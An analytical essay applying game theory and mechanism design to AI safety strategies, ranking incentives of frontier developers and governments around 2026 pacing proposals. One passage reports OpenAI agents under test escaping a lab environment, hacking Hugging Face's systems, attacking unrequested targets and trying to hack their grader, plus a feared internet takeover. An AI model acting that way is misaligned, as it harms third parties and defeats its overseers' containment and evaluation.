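# Designing AI safety strategies that powerful actors have reason to follow

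## Why a plan that would work if everyone followed it can still fail

An AI safety strategy is a plan to lower the risk of serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some strategies have companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Others cap the computing power used for training, or rely on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of new capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Almost all of them depend on a fairly small group of powerful actors. These are the frontier developers, which are the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, and the governments that could regulate them. These actors compete with one another, and any of them can refuse a plan, or accept it and cheat. The people who write plans rarely have the power to stop them. The tools for designing a strategy under that constraint come mostly from game theory,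 the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and from economists' work on institutions and treaties.

Judging a plan means answering two separate questions, because a plan can pass either one and fail the other. The safety question is whether the outcome would be safe under universal adoption, the case in which every actor able to defeat the plan follows it. The incentive question is whether each of those actors would follow the plan, given what it expects the others to do.

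*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes two ways that climate plans have failed. In 1988, a conference in Toronto concluded that the world should cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, but emissions rose 32 per cent through 2004. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to meet the target, and none did. Barrett's explanation is that a country that cuts alone bears the cost and gets little of the benefit. The UN's climate framework convention had the opposite problem. When Barrett wrote, almost every country had joined and all of them complied, but the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions.

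### Two developers and four numbers

Suppose two developers, A and B, agree that neither will train a more capable model until its current one passes certain safety tests. Each can comply or race ahead and train anyway. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first in each cell. A payoff is how much the developer itself values an outcome, including any value it puts on safety.

| | B complies | B races |
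|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by racing. Racing is A's best response in either case, meaning the choice with the highest payoff given what B does. A choice that is best whatever the others do is called a dominant strategy, and because the table is symmetric, racing is B's dominant strategy too. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by complying. Mutual racing is an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual compliance is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by breaking the agreement. This situation is called the prisoner's dilemma.

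This can happen even if neither developer is reckless or misinformed. Both strongly prefer mutual compliance to mutual racing, and both could honestly say so in public.

Suppose the payoff from racing alone falls from 4 to 2 for each developer while the other payoffs stay the same, perhaps because both now think a rushed model could seriously damage them too. If B complies, A now does better by complying (3 against 2). If B races, A still does better by racing (1 against 0). Mutual compliance has become an equilibrium, but mutual racing is still one too. This situation is usually called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together, and who go after a hare instead if they doubt the others.

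A's choice here depends on how likely it thinks B is to comply. If that probability is *p*, complying is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so complying is better when *p* exceeds one half. If falling behind would be ruinous, so that complying alone is worth −4 instead of 0, the threshold rises to five-sixths. Two developers that both want the agreement to hold can then end up racing because each sees a one-in-five chance that the other won't comply. In the original table, the same calculation puts racing ahead by exactly 1 at every value of *p*, so reassuring A that B will comply would not change A's choice.

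In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett grants that many problems are coordination games, in which every party wants to do what the others are doing, but argues that the hard ones resemble the prisoner's dilemma. He objects to arguments that start from coordination games and conclude that cooperation is not much of a challenge for states. A single treaty can involve both kinds of problem. If members impose trade sanctions on outsiders, each country may want to join once enough others have, but supplying the shared benefit remains a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett also warns against reading too much into two-player tables, since adding even a third player makes a large qualitative difference. Formal models of AI races add some of the missing detail, but two players are enough to show why a plan must separately address whether each party has reason to follow it.

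### Incentive compatibility and voluntary participation

Economists ran into the same problem when they started to treat institutions as things to design. Ledyard (1989) points out in *Incentive Compatibility* that it is relatively easy to think of a process that will achieve its goal if all participants follow the rules. But participants may not want to follow them. Leonid Hurwicz addressed this problem in 1972 with the concept of incentive compatibility. A process is incentive compatible when participants would not find it advantageous to break its rules. His paper started the field of mechanism design, which works backwards from a desired outcome to rules that self-interested people would follow.

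According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Hurwicz's standard for incentive compatibility required honesty to be a dominant strategy, one that serves each participant best whatever the others do. Later economists often accepted an equilibrium, in which each participant does at least as well by following the rules as by any alternative, provided it expects the others to follow them. Most AI safety plans can meet at most this weaker standard. Whether actors comply then depends on what they expect the others to do, as in the stag hunt.

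Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives a simple example. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a trade at the midpoint. If both are honest, every worthwhile trade happens.

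But a seller who values the object at $0 does better by lying. Honesty earns this seller $10 from the $20 buyer and $50 from the $100 buyer, or $30 on average. Claiming to value the object at $80 loses the sale to the $20 buyer but earns $90 from the $100 buyer, or $45 on average. The plan therefore fails the incentive question, even though it would work perfectly if everyone followed it.

Myerson's repair gives up some beneficial trades so that neither side gains by lying. When one side is eager to trade and the other reluctant, the mediator now recommends a trade only five times in six, at a price that leaves the reluctant side with no gain. The eager seller then expects $33.33 whether he is honest or lies, so honesty is an equilibrium. The mediator can't reward honesty further by raising the price, because a buyer who values the object at $20 would refuse to pay more than that, a limit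 Myerson calls a participation constraint. Because the plan must both keep honesty worthwhile and keep the reluctant side willing to trade, one time in twelve the parties miss a trade that would have helped them both.

Some loss is hard to avoid when a plan must give actors reason to follow it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that when the buyer's and seller's possible values form overlapping continuous ranges, no mechanism without an outside subsidy can secure every worthwhile trade while keeping honesty an equilibrium and participation voluntary. For AI safety, this suggests that the best plan actors will follow may be visibly worse than the best plan anyone can write down, so critics are wrong to judge it against that ideal.

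AI developers have both kinds of secrets that Myerson's theory covers. They know more than outsiders about what their unreleased models can do (hidden information), and they could start an undeclared training run (hidden action). Under the revelation principle, if actors are rational, any equilibrium of any institution is equivalent to an incentive-compatible plan, meaning one in which honesty and obedience are each participant's best policy. So if no such plan reaches an outcome, no other arrangement of committees, votes or reports will reach it either. Myerson, in *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem* (1977), was one of several economists who developed these ideas independently in the 1970s.

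The Royal Swedish Academy's survey warns that a mechanism with a good equilibrium may also have bad ones, and that participants may end up in a bad one. It also describes a problem with public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped pay for them. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a fully efficient way to fund public goods, but it works only if participation is mandatory, because some people would prefer to stay out. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that when participation is voluntary and the decision must be unanimous, the chance of funding a project tends to zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows the project could make them all better off. A safer AI industry has much in common with a public good, and nobody can currently make participation mandatory for every government.

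### Agreements without an enforcer

Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studied commercial dealings, such as those between a buyer and a seller, in which no outside party enforces the terms, judges violations or imposes penalties. Each party stops cooperating if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. Telser's chapter *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (1987) explains that an injured party can only end the agreement, so the loss of future benefits is the only deterrent.

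Under Telser's rule, parties can escape the prisoner's dilemma if they meet repeatedly. In the first table, a developer that breaks the agreement gets 4 instead of 3 in that round. If the agreement then collapses, it gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, so a developer that cares enough about later rounds will comply. This requires that there be later rounds, which is doubtful in AI if one side's lead could settle the contest permanently.

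*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that no third party can enforce. In both of its models, when many countries share a resource, a treaty can do little to improve on what they would do without one. Barrett's later article on the international commons adds that a state can refuse to sign, or sign and then choose not to comply. A plan therefore has to meet two conditions. Joining and complying must be worth at least as much to an actor as staying out (the participation condition), and once the actor has joined, complying must be worth at least as much as secretly breaking the rules (the compliance condition).

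Barrett's pessimism probably applies only partly to AI. Far fewer states and companies are near the AI frontier than there are countries emitting greenhouse gases, and he finds small groups easier to hold together. Governments can also fine companies, so an agreement among developers in one country need not be self-enforcing. It would then depend partly on whether the government has reason to enforce it.

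### The same requirement in AI safety planning

Writers on AI safety have reached similar standards informally. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, publishes a checklist for safety plans. Its "Sufficient" criterion covers the safety question, requiring that the world should end up in a good state if people carry out all the actions in the plan. Its "Feasible" criterion covers the incentive question, and BlueDot says it generally excludes plans that "require actors to take significant actions against their own interests". Evaluators using the checklist also ask how a plan would deal with actors who don't participate or who actively oppose it.

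The words "generally" and "significant" rightly leave room for judgement. Companies regularly accept small sacrifices, and a criterion that allowed none would exclude nearly everything worth doing.

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that governing frontier AI takes standards for what counts as safe and secure enough, incentives for leading developers to follow them, and evidence that they do. He prefers that the US federal government supply the incentives by fining violators, but he also lists procurement rules, insurance terms and investors' checks as other incentives. Evidence can come from company disclosures, outside assessments and protected whistleblowers.

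Brundage doesn't claim that the triad is complete, but it is useful for designing plans because it shows that each part is nearly useless alone. A company can't be fined for a violation that nobody has defined. And a standard that every company privately intends to follow may still fail if each suspects the others of ignoring it. Brundage thinks this suspicion is already driving some corner-cutting.

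### Unwilling, unable or unsure

When an actor doesn't comply, the reason matters, because a remedy for one reason can do nothing for another.

An unwilling actor would break the rules even if it were certain that everyone else was following them. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and only changing the payoffs helps. Canada seems to have been an unwilling actor under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Barrett reports that the government that ratified the treaty did not adopt the policies needed to comply, and in 2005 the country's emissions were 30 per cent above its target.

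A plan can fail because some actors who want to comply can't. A government may lack the expertise or the internal control to make its own agencies and companies follow a treaty. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of the campaign group ControlAI's treaty proposal, argues that the proposal would probably struggle in China because it rests on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party systems work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) refers to loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that can't reliably control its own systems can't fully guarantee a promise about what they will do. Larger penalties don't give actors the abilities they lack, and may persuade them not to sign.

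In the stag hunt, an actor would comply if it expected its rivals to, but it is unsure what they will do. It needs verification, a way for the parties to check one another's compliance. Amodo (2026) argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that verification technology could let the two governments pace automated AI development without naively trusting each other. This argument holds if uncertainty is the main obstacle. Verification alone would not stop a government that would rather race even if it knew its rival was complying.

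In practice, an actor can have several reasons for not following a plan, and one that is unwilling to comply has a reason to say it is only unsure whether its rivals will. One test is whether the actor would comply if it had the means to and solid proof that its rivals were complying. If it would still race, reassuring it about its rivals would not be enough to change its behavior.

### Can a plan that nobody would follow today still be useful?

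The main objection to judging plans by actors' current incentives is that incentives change. A plan that every major actor would reject this year might become acceptable after an accident, an election or a technical advance, and someone needs to have worked it out beforehand. If planners consider only what actors already want to do, they will mostly describe the status quo.

Recent events give the objection some force. AI Frontiers reports that on July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the message, after months of security scares and incidents of their own. Still, endorsing such a request requires very little of a company. Holding back a profitable model while a rival releases one would be a much greater sacrifice,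 so the endorsement is weak evidence that either company would do it.

In mechanism design, *The design of resource allocation mechanisms* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1977) describes an approach that does not treat existing institutions as the only legitimate object of study, "yet recognizes constraints that disqualify naive Utopias". That approach seems right for AI plans too. A plan can reasonably require something that no actor would do today, but its proponents should then explain what would change the actors' minds. For the first table, that means identifying what would bring the 4 down to 2, who would do it and why they would want to. Citing "political will" is not enough, because politicians' incentives also need explaining.

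How much a plan can achieve by only setting a target depends on the kind of problem. In a stag hunt, each side will comply if it expects the other to, so publishing a credible plan may help somewhat by itself because it gives each side a reason to expect that. In a prisoner's dilemma, publishing a plan changes nothing until someone changes the payoffs, and a developer that complies early to set an example gets the lowest payoff, 0.

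## Finding out which actors matter and what they want

The payoffs for Developers A and B were made up. Real companies and governments don't publish theirs, so a planner has to decide whose payoffs matter and then estimate them from what those actors say, spend and do.

### Who belongs on the list

An actor belongs on the list if it could defeat the plan alone, or if an actor with that power needs its consent. Campaigners, academics and customers can matter a great deal, but only by influencing someone on the list.

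Which actors could defeat a plan depends on the plan. Suppose the leading developers agree to stop improving their models for a fixed period. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the research institute Epoch AI finds that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The makers of those models probably couldn't defeat a two-month stop, but they might well defeat a one-year stop. They may be less capable on their own than the four-month gap suggests, because some developers train on the output of stronger models and would have less to copy if the leaders stopped. A planner who is unsure whether they could defeat the plan should still list them, since listing an actor doesn't commit anyone to getting its agreement.

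Other actors' consent matters both when a developer follows a safety strategy and when it abandons one. The developer may need its board's approval to hold a model back, and it needs chips and data centres to develop models faster.

Several groups can share power inside one company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public, describes a trust that elects a majority of the board and is run by people with no financial stake in the company. The seven founders will hold a single share that gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters that go to shareholders generally. Staff will get shares that vote on a few limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders and trustees therefore belong on the list of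 actors who matter. Ordinary investors can't outvote the founders, so they influence the company mainly by deciding whether to fund it.

Staff also have influence because they can work elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks recruits who chose the company because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He finds that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz cautions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may cite such a practice partly to seem a good fit.

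Suppliers could stop a developer from racing, but they usually profit when it races. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic depends on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic and resell its models. Anthropic rents computing power from a direct rival, SpaceXAI, for up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

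Governments matter because they can punish companies for holding back, as well as for racing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. A developer that promises to limit how its models are used needs the government to at least tolerate those limits.

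### Ranking the four outcomes

For each actor on the list, the planner ranks four outcomes in that actor's order of preference: everyone complies, everyone except this actor complies, only this actor complies, and nobody complies. The planner first has to define "complies" exactly, because an actor may rank a two-month testing delay differently from a permanent cap on training.

Two comparisons matter most in judging whether an actor will keep an agreement. An actor that would rather be the only one to break the agreement than have everyone comply has reason to cheat even when the agreement is working. If it would rather race along with everyone else than comply alone, it will abandon an agreement that it expects others to break. The planner notes the evidence beside each comparison, or writes "unknown" if there isn't any, because later readers may mistake a guess for a finding.

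Public statements alone are weak evidence, since even a company that intends to race may call for restraint because it wants its rivals to slow down. The planner should check what companies say against what their lobbyists request from legislators, where they spend money, and what they did the last time restraint put them at a disadvantage. A past choice counts for more when it resembles the one the plan requires. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is good evidence that the company will accept large losses to limit how customers use its models, but much weaker evidence that it would delay a better model while OpenAI released one.

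Assuming that only money matters would also be a mistake. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) treat companies as profit-seekers to study a bad case, but they don't think the assumption is realistic. They warn that it can become self-fulfilling, because a developer that expects purely selfish rivals has less reason to cooperate with them.

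### Five factors that affect compliance

In a paper written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield identify five factors that help companies cooperate on safety. Four concern the payoffs from the four outcomes, which they label *a* to *d*.

| Outcome | Payoff | Factor that favours compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies | *a* | Shared upside: *a* is high |
| Only this actor complies | *b* | Low exposure: complying alone costs little, so *b* is not very low |
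| Only this actor breaks ranks | *c* | Low advantage: *c* is low |
| Nobody complies | *d* | Shared downside: *d* is low |

The remaining factor, high trust, is the probability *p* that the actor gives to the other side complying. In the two-player case, complying is the better choice when

*p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*).

The left side is what the actor gains by complying if the other actor also complies, weighted by how likely the other is to comply. The right side is what the actor loses by complying if the other actor races.

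In the trust dilemma between A and B, where *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1, the threshold for *p* was one-half. Raising *a* to 4 lowers it to one-third. So does raising *b* to 0.5, lowering *c* to 1, or lowering *d* to 0.5. A planner can therefore choose whichever change is easiest to make.

In the prisoner's dilemma, *c* is above *a*, so only raising *a* or lowering *c* can make mutual compliance an equilibrium. Measures that protect a lone complier, or that make a general race look worse, can't do this by themselves.

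Most real measures affect several payoffs at once. Askell and colleagues point out that fines for neglecting safety lower both *c* and *d*, while customers who pay more for safe products raise *a* and *b*. When rivals are close, *c* rises because a small shortcut could decide who leads, and trust falls because each side knows the other is tempted. Trust can also build on itself or collapse, since a company that sees its rival's trust in it fall has reason to trust the rival less.

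Employees have tried to build trust between the companies directly. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter that staff wrote during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. They argued that the government was dividing the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, and that this worked only if none of them knew where the others stood. The companies' fear was reasonable, because OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

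The model's designers acknowledge its limits. Companies can partly comply, neglect safety without deciding to, or misread a rival's actions. The analysis also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which is not true in every industry.

### Companies and states are not single minds

A single preference ranking for "Anthropic" or "the United States" hides internal disagreements that can lead to broken promises. One source of trouble is the principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as a shareholder or voter, relies on an agent, such as an executive or minister, who has different goals and usually knows more. A chief executive may sincerely promise careful testing while a team with a deadline skips part of it. Trustees who want caution may depend on executives to tell them how dangerous a model is.

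In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described a related problem for diplomats, which he called a two-level game. A negotiator bargains with both foreign governments and a domestic audience, and needs a deal that both will accept. In the US, for example, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Putnam called the set of agreements that the domestic audience would approve the win-set. If two countries' win-sets don't overlap, their leaders can't make a lasting deal even if both want one.

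Putnam also distinguished a negotiator who chooses to break a promise from one who can't get it approved at home. The other side may struggle to tell them apart, so a negotiator can exaggerate domestic opposition to win better terms.

The planner should therefore rank the outcomes separately for each group that can block compliance, then ask whose ranking would prevail. A chief executive also faces something like Putnam's two tables, because any deal with rivals must satisfy the people who fund and staff the company.

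### Anthropic's ranking

Anthropic is a useful test case for the procedure because it had to disclose a lot about its business for its planned share offering. Compliance here means pacing of the kind Amodei proposes, which outside evaluators would confirm.

There is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders prefer everyone complying to everyone racing. Amodei and two co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter in which AI companies' staff asked for pacing tools. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later more than 1,300. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down.

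He had thought earlier proposals to slow AI made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face in July.

The agents belonged to OpenAI. 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reported that models being tested had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system. Amodei stresses that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to, and tried to hack the system grading their work. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

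This belief makes racing look worse whether or not others race, so it lowers both *c* and *d*. Amodei also thinks today's models are so useful for safety research that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which raises *a*. But his worry about AI building AI works partly in the opposite direction, because if each model speeds up work on the next, a developer that races while others hold back could gain a lead that keeps growing, which raises *c*.

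Anthropic also has a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. Suppose this risk lowers A's and B's payoffs by 2 each whenever either of them races. In their original prisoner's dilemma, complying alone is now worth −2, racing alone is worth 2, and mutual racing is worth −1. Mutual compliance is still worth 3, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a trust dilemma. However, this change depends on A and B being able to remove the risk by complying. If a third developer will race anyway, all four original payoffs fall by 2, and neither A's nor B's best choice changes.

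Complying alone is probably the worst outcome for Anthropic. It kept improving its models after Amodei concluded that the industry should slow down, which suggests that it prefers racing with the others to slowing down alone. Mowshowitz reads the filing the same way. He says that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will pace its development only if the industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

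Its finances show why. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80 per cent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Some of those customers would have bought an older model without a new one, so a delay would cost Anthropic less revenue than this figure suggests. But a rival with a newer model could take many of those customers. Anthropic has also committed to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, regardless of sales. Its payments to SpaceXAI alone should reach about $3.1 billion a month, more than half of its average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

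Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or substantial parts of its lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. The evidence suggests that Anthropic will make limited sacrifices even if its competitors don't, but not that it would be willing to fall behind them.

The record doesn't show whether Anthropic would rather have everyone comply with an agreement or be the only one to break it. This is the most important comparison because it would show whether verification could be enough to keep Anthropic in the agreement.

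### Sincere preference or commercial strategy?

Other executives voiced support for Amodei in September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But neither endorsed the full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. In that case, companies would still be racing to develop those capabilities internally.

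OpenAI's earlier endorsement of the staff letter was cautious too. It referred to a need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Altman sounded more definite when he told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that he had discussed it with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

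These statements may reflect a sincere preference for mutual restraint. Executives who fear a catastrophe but can't slow down alone would probably ask governments to slow everyone. The letter fits this reading, since its signatories acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down by itself. The number of signatories suggests that the concern extends well beyond a few executives managing their companies' reputations.

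Evidence also supports the commercial reading. Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown could protect the current leaders at a time when prices are falling and no company keeps the best model for long. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu of the Wharton School as saying that the company is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. The filing is weak evidence for either reading, because any company selling shares has legal reasons to list whatever might go wrong.

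The two readings have similar implications for a planner, because on both, the leading developers prefer general compliance to a general race. The readings differ on which terms the developers would accept and whether they would cheat. An executive who mainly fears catastrophe should accept a deal even if the company loses its lead, while one who mainly wants to protect market share will accept only a deal that keeps the company in front, and may cheat if it falls behind.

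As a direct test, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also cites AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely, and those reasons would still apply if everyone stopped. So he may want everyone to slow down but not stop, and a planner shouldn't count his support for a slowdown as support for a pause.

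The companies' next actions should be more informative. A company that sincerely supports binding limits would keep asking for them after its shares had sold and after a rival had overtaken it, and its lobbyists would ask for the same limits in private. It would also give evaluators the access it promised. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have so far fallen short of full employee-like access, but he attributes this partly to the need to protect trade secrets, which a sincere company would also need to do.

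### The US government's ranking

Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The remark suggests that he puts a high value on the United States racing while others hold back, and a very low value on it holding back while others race. We can't tell from the remark whether he would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race if China's compliance could be proved.

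The administration has taken small cooperative steps. It has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and has produced a voluntary accord with US companies. A hotline shows that officials believe the US and China share some dangers, but it doesn't require either country to slow down.

Other parts of the government can take different positions. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, and in September a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation. Companies that want to coordinate a slowdown may need the government's help with antitrust law, so it could block an industry plan by doing nothing.

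Voters are the domestic audience for any agreement. The Irish Times reported that the costs and benefits of the AI boom had become a central issue in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. This shows that voters care about AI, but not which outcome they prefer. Some may fear a catastrophe, while others object to a data centre near their homes. A poll only on whether AI should slow down can't separate people who want their country to slow down alone from people who want it to slow down only if China does. Pollsters would have to ask about each of the four outcomes separately. Until they do, voters' preferences should be recorded as unknown.

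### China's ranking

China matters in any long slowdown because its developers offer strong models at lower prices. People disagree about how quickly those developers could overtake a US industry that had slowed. Alberto thinks China is too far behind to threaten the American lead, but the four-month gap for freely downloadable models suggests a closer race.

The clearest evidence of China's attitude comes from the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, which attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Alberto also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but a planner should find the original remark before treating it as Xi's view.

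This hostility is weak evidence of how China ranks mutual restraint in general. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants any slowdown to keep China from overtaking the United States and backs restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Under that plan, "everyone complies" means China agrees to stay behind. China could reject those terms and still accept equal limits on both countries.

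China's leaders also depend on people who may disagree with them, including officials in different ministries and the companies that build the models. A planner can reasonably guess that Beijing's least preferred outcome is holding back alone. The planner doesn't know whether Beijing would prefer equal, verified limits or a race, so they should work through the design for both cases.

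## Working out what kind of race the actors are in

After ranking the four outcomes for each actor, a planner can tell what kind of race the actors are in and which remedy the plan therefore needs.

| Kind of race | What the actors would do if sure their rivals would comply | What the plan must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma | All would comply | Assurance that rivals are complying |
| Prisoner's dilemma | All would race, although all prefer general compliance to a general race | Enforcement that makes racing alone pay less |
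| One-sided race | The leader would comply and the laggard would race | A penalty, reward or barrier aimed at the laggard |
| Deadlock | All would race, and all prefer a general race to general compliance | Rules from outside, or a change in what the actors gain by racing |

In a deadlock the actors have no shared goal for an agreement to protect, even if their race is terrible for everyone else.

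Incomplete rankings can fit several rows. Anthropic's ranking, for example, fits both a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma. Formal models of AI races can't supply the missing parts of a ranking, but they show which facts would move an actor from one row to another.

Some models assume what kind of race the actors are in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each economy's security equals its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. An economy that pauses alone becomes less secure. But this measure of security has no term for disaster, so no amount of danger could make a pause worthwhile. The model also doesn't always produce a prisoner's dilemma. If both economies gain one unit of capability, each one's security changes by 1 − ψ, so when ψ is below 1, both prefer racing together to pausing together, and the game is a deadlock.

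The diagnosis can also depend on the period the payoffs cover. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely get 2 each per round, and two who both develop safely get 1, so the race looks like a deadlock when judged by a single round. Over the whole game, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe ones expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a final loss. If the risk of that loss exceeds about 13 per cent, both players would do better if both were safe. A planner should therefore compare payoffs over the whole race.

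### The first model: more teams, more information, more risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

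Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* teams, it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If *e* and µ are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent.

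Information can make things worse. For *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to have a chance of winning. If capabilities are public, the leading team also cuts corners when it sees a rival close behind.

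Neither result always holds. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, making everyone's capability public lowers the risk from 78 to 67 per cent. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

The model also leaves out much of what a planner cares about. It assumes that someone always wins, that teams cannot make agreements, and that no team considers disaster worse than a rival's victory. The last assumption matters most because it rules out an actor that would rather lose than risk catastrophe.

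### When knowing about rivals helps

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow the weaker side to win by luck. They use "decisiveness" to mean how strongly a lead affects the chance of victory. In a highly decisive race, a tiny lead almost guarantees victory. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety improves the chance of winning more.

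Public information about capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information makes the race safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6, and more dangerous above that. Decisiveness has no natural unit, so a planner can't look up a value for AI development and compare it with 6.

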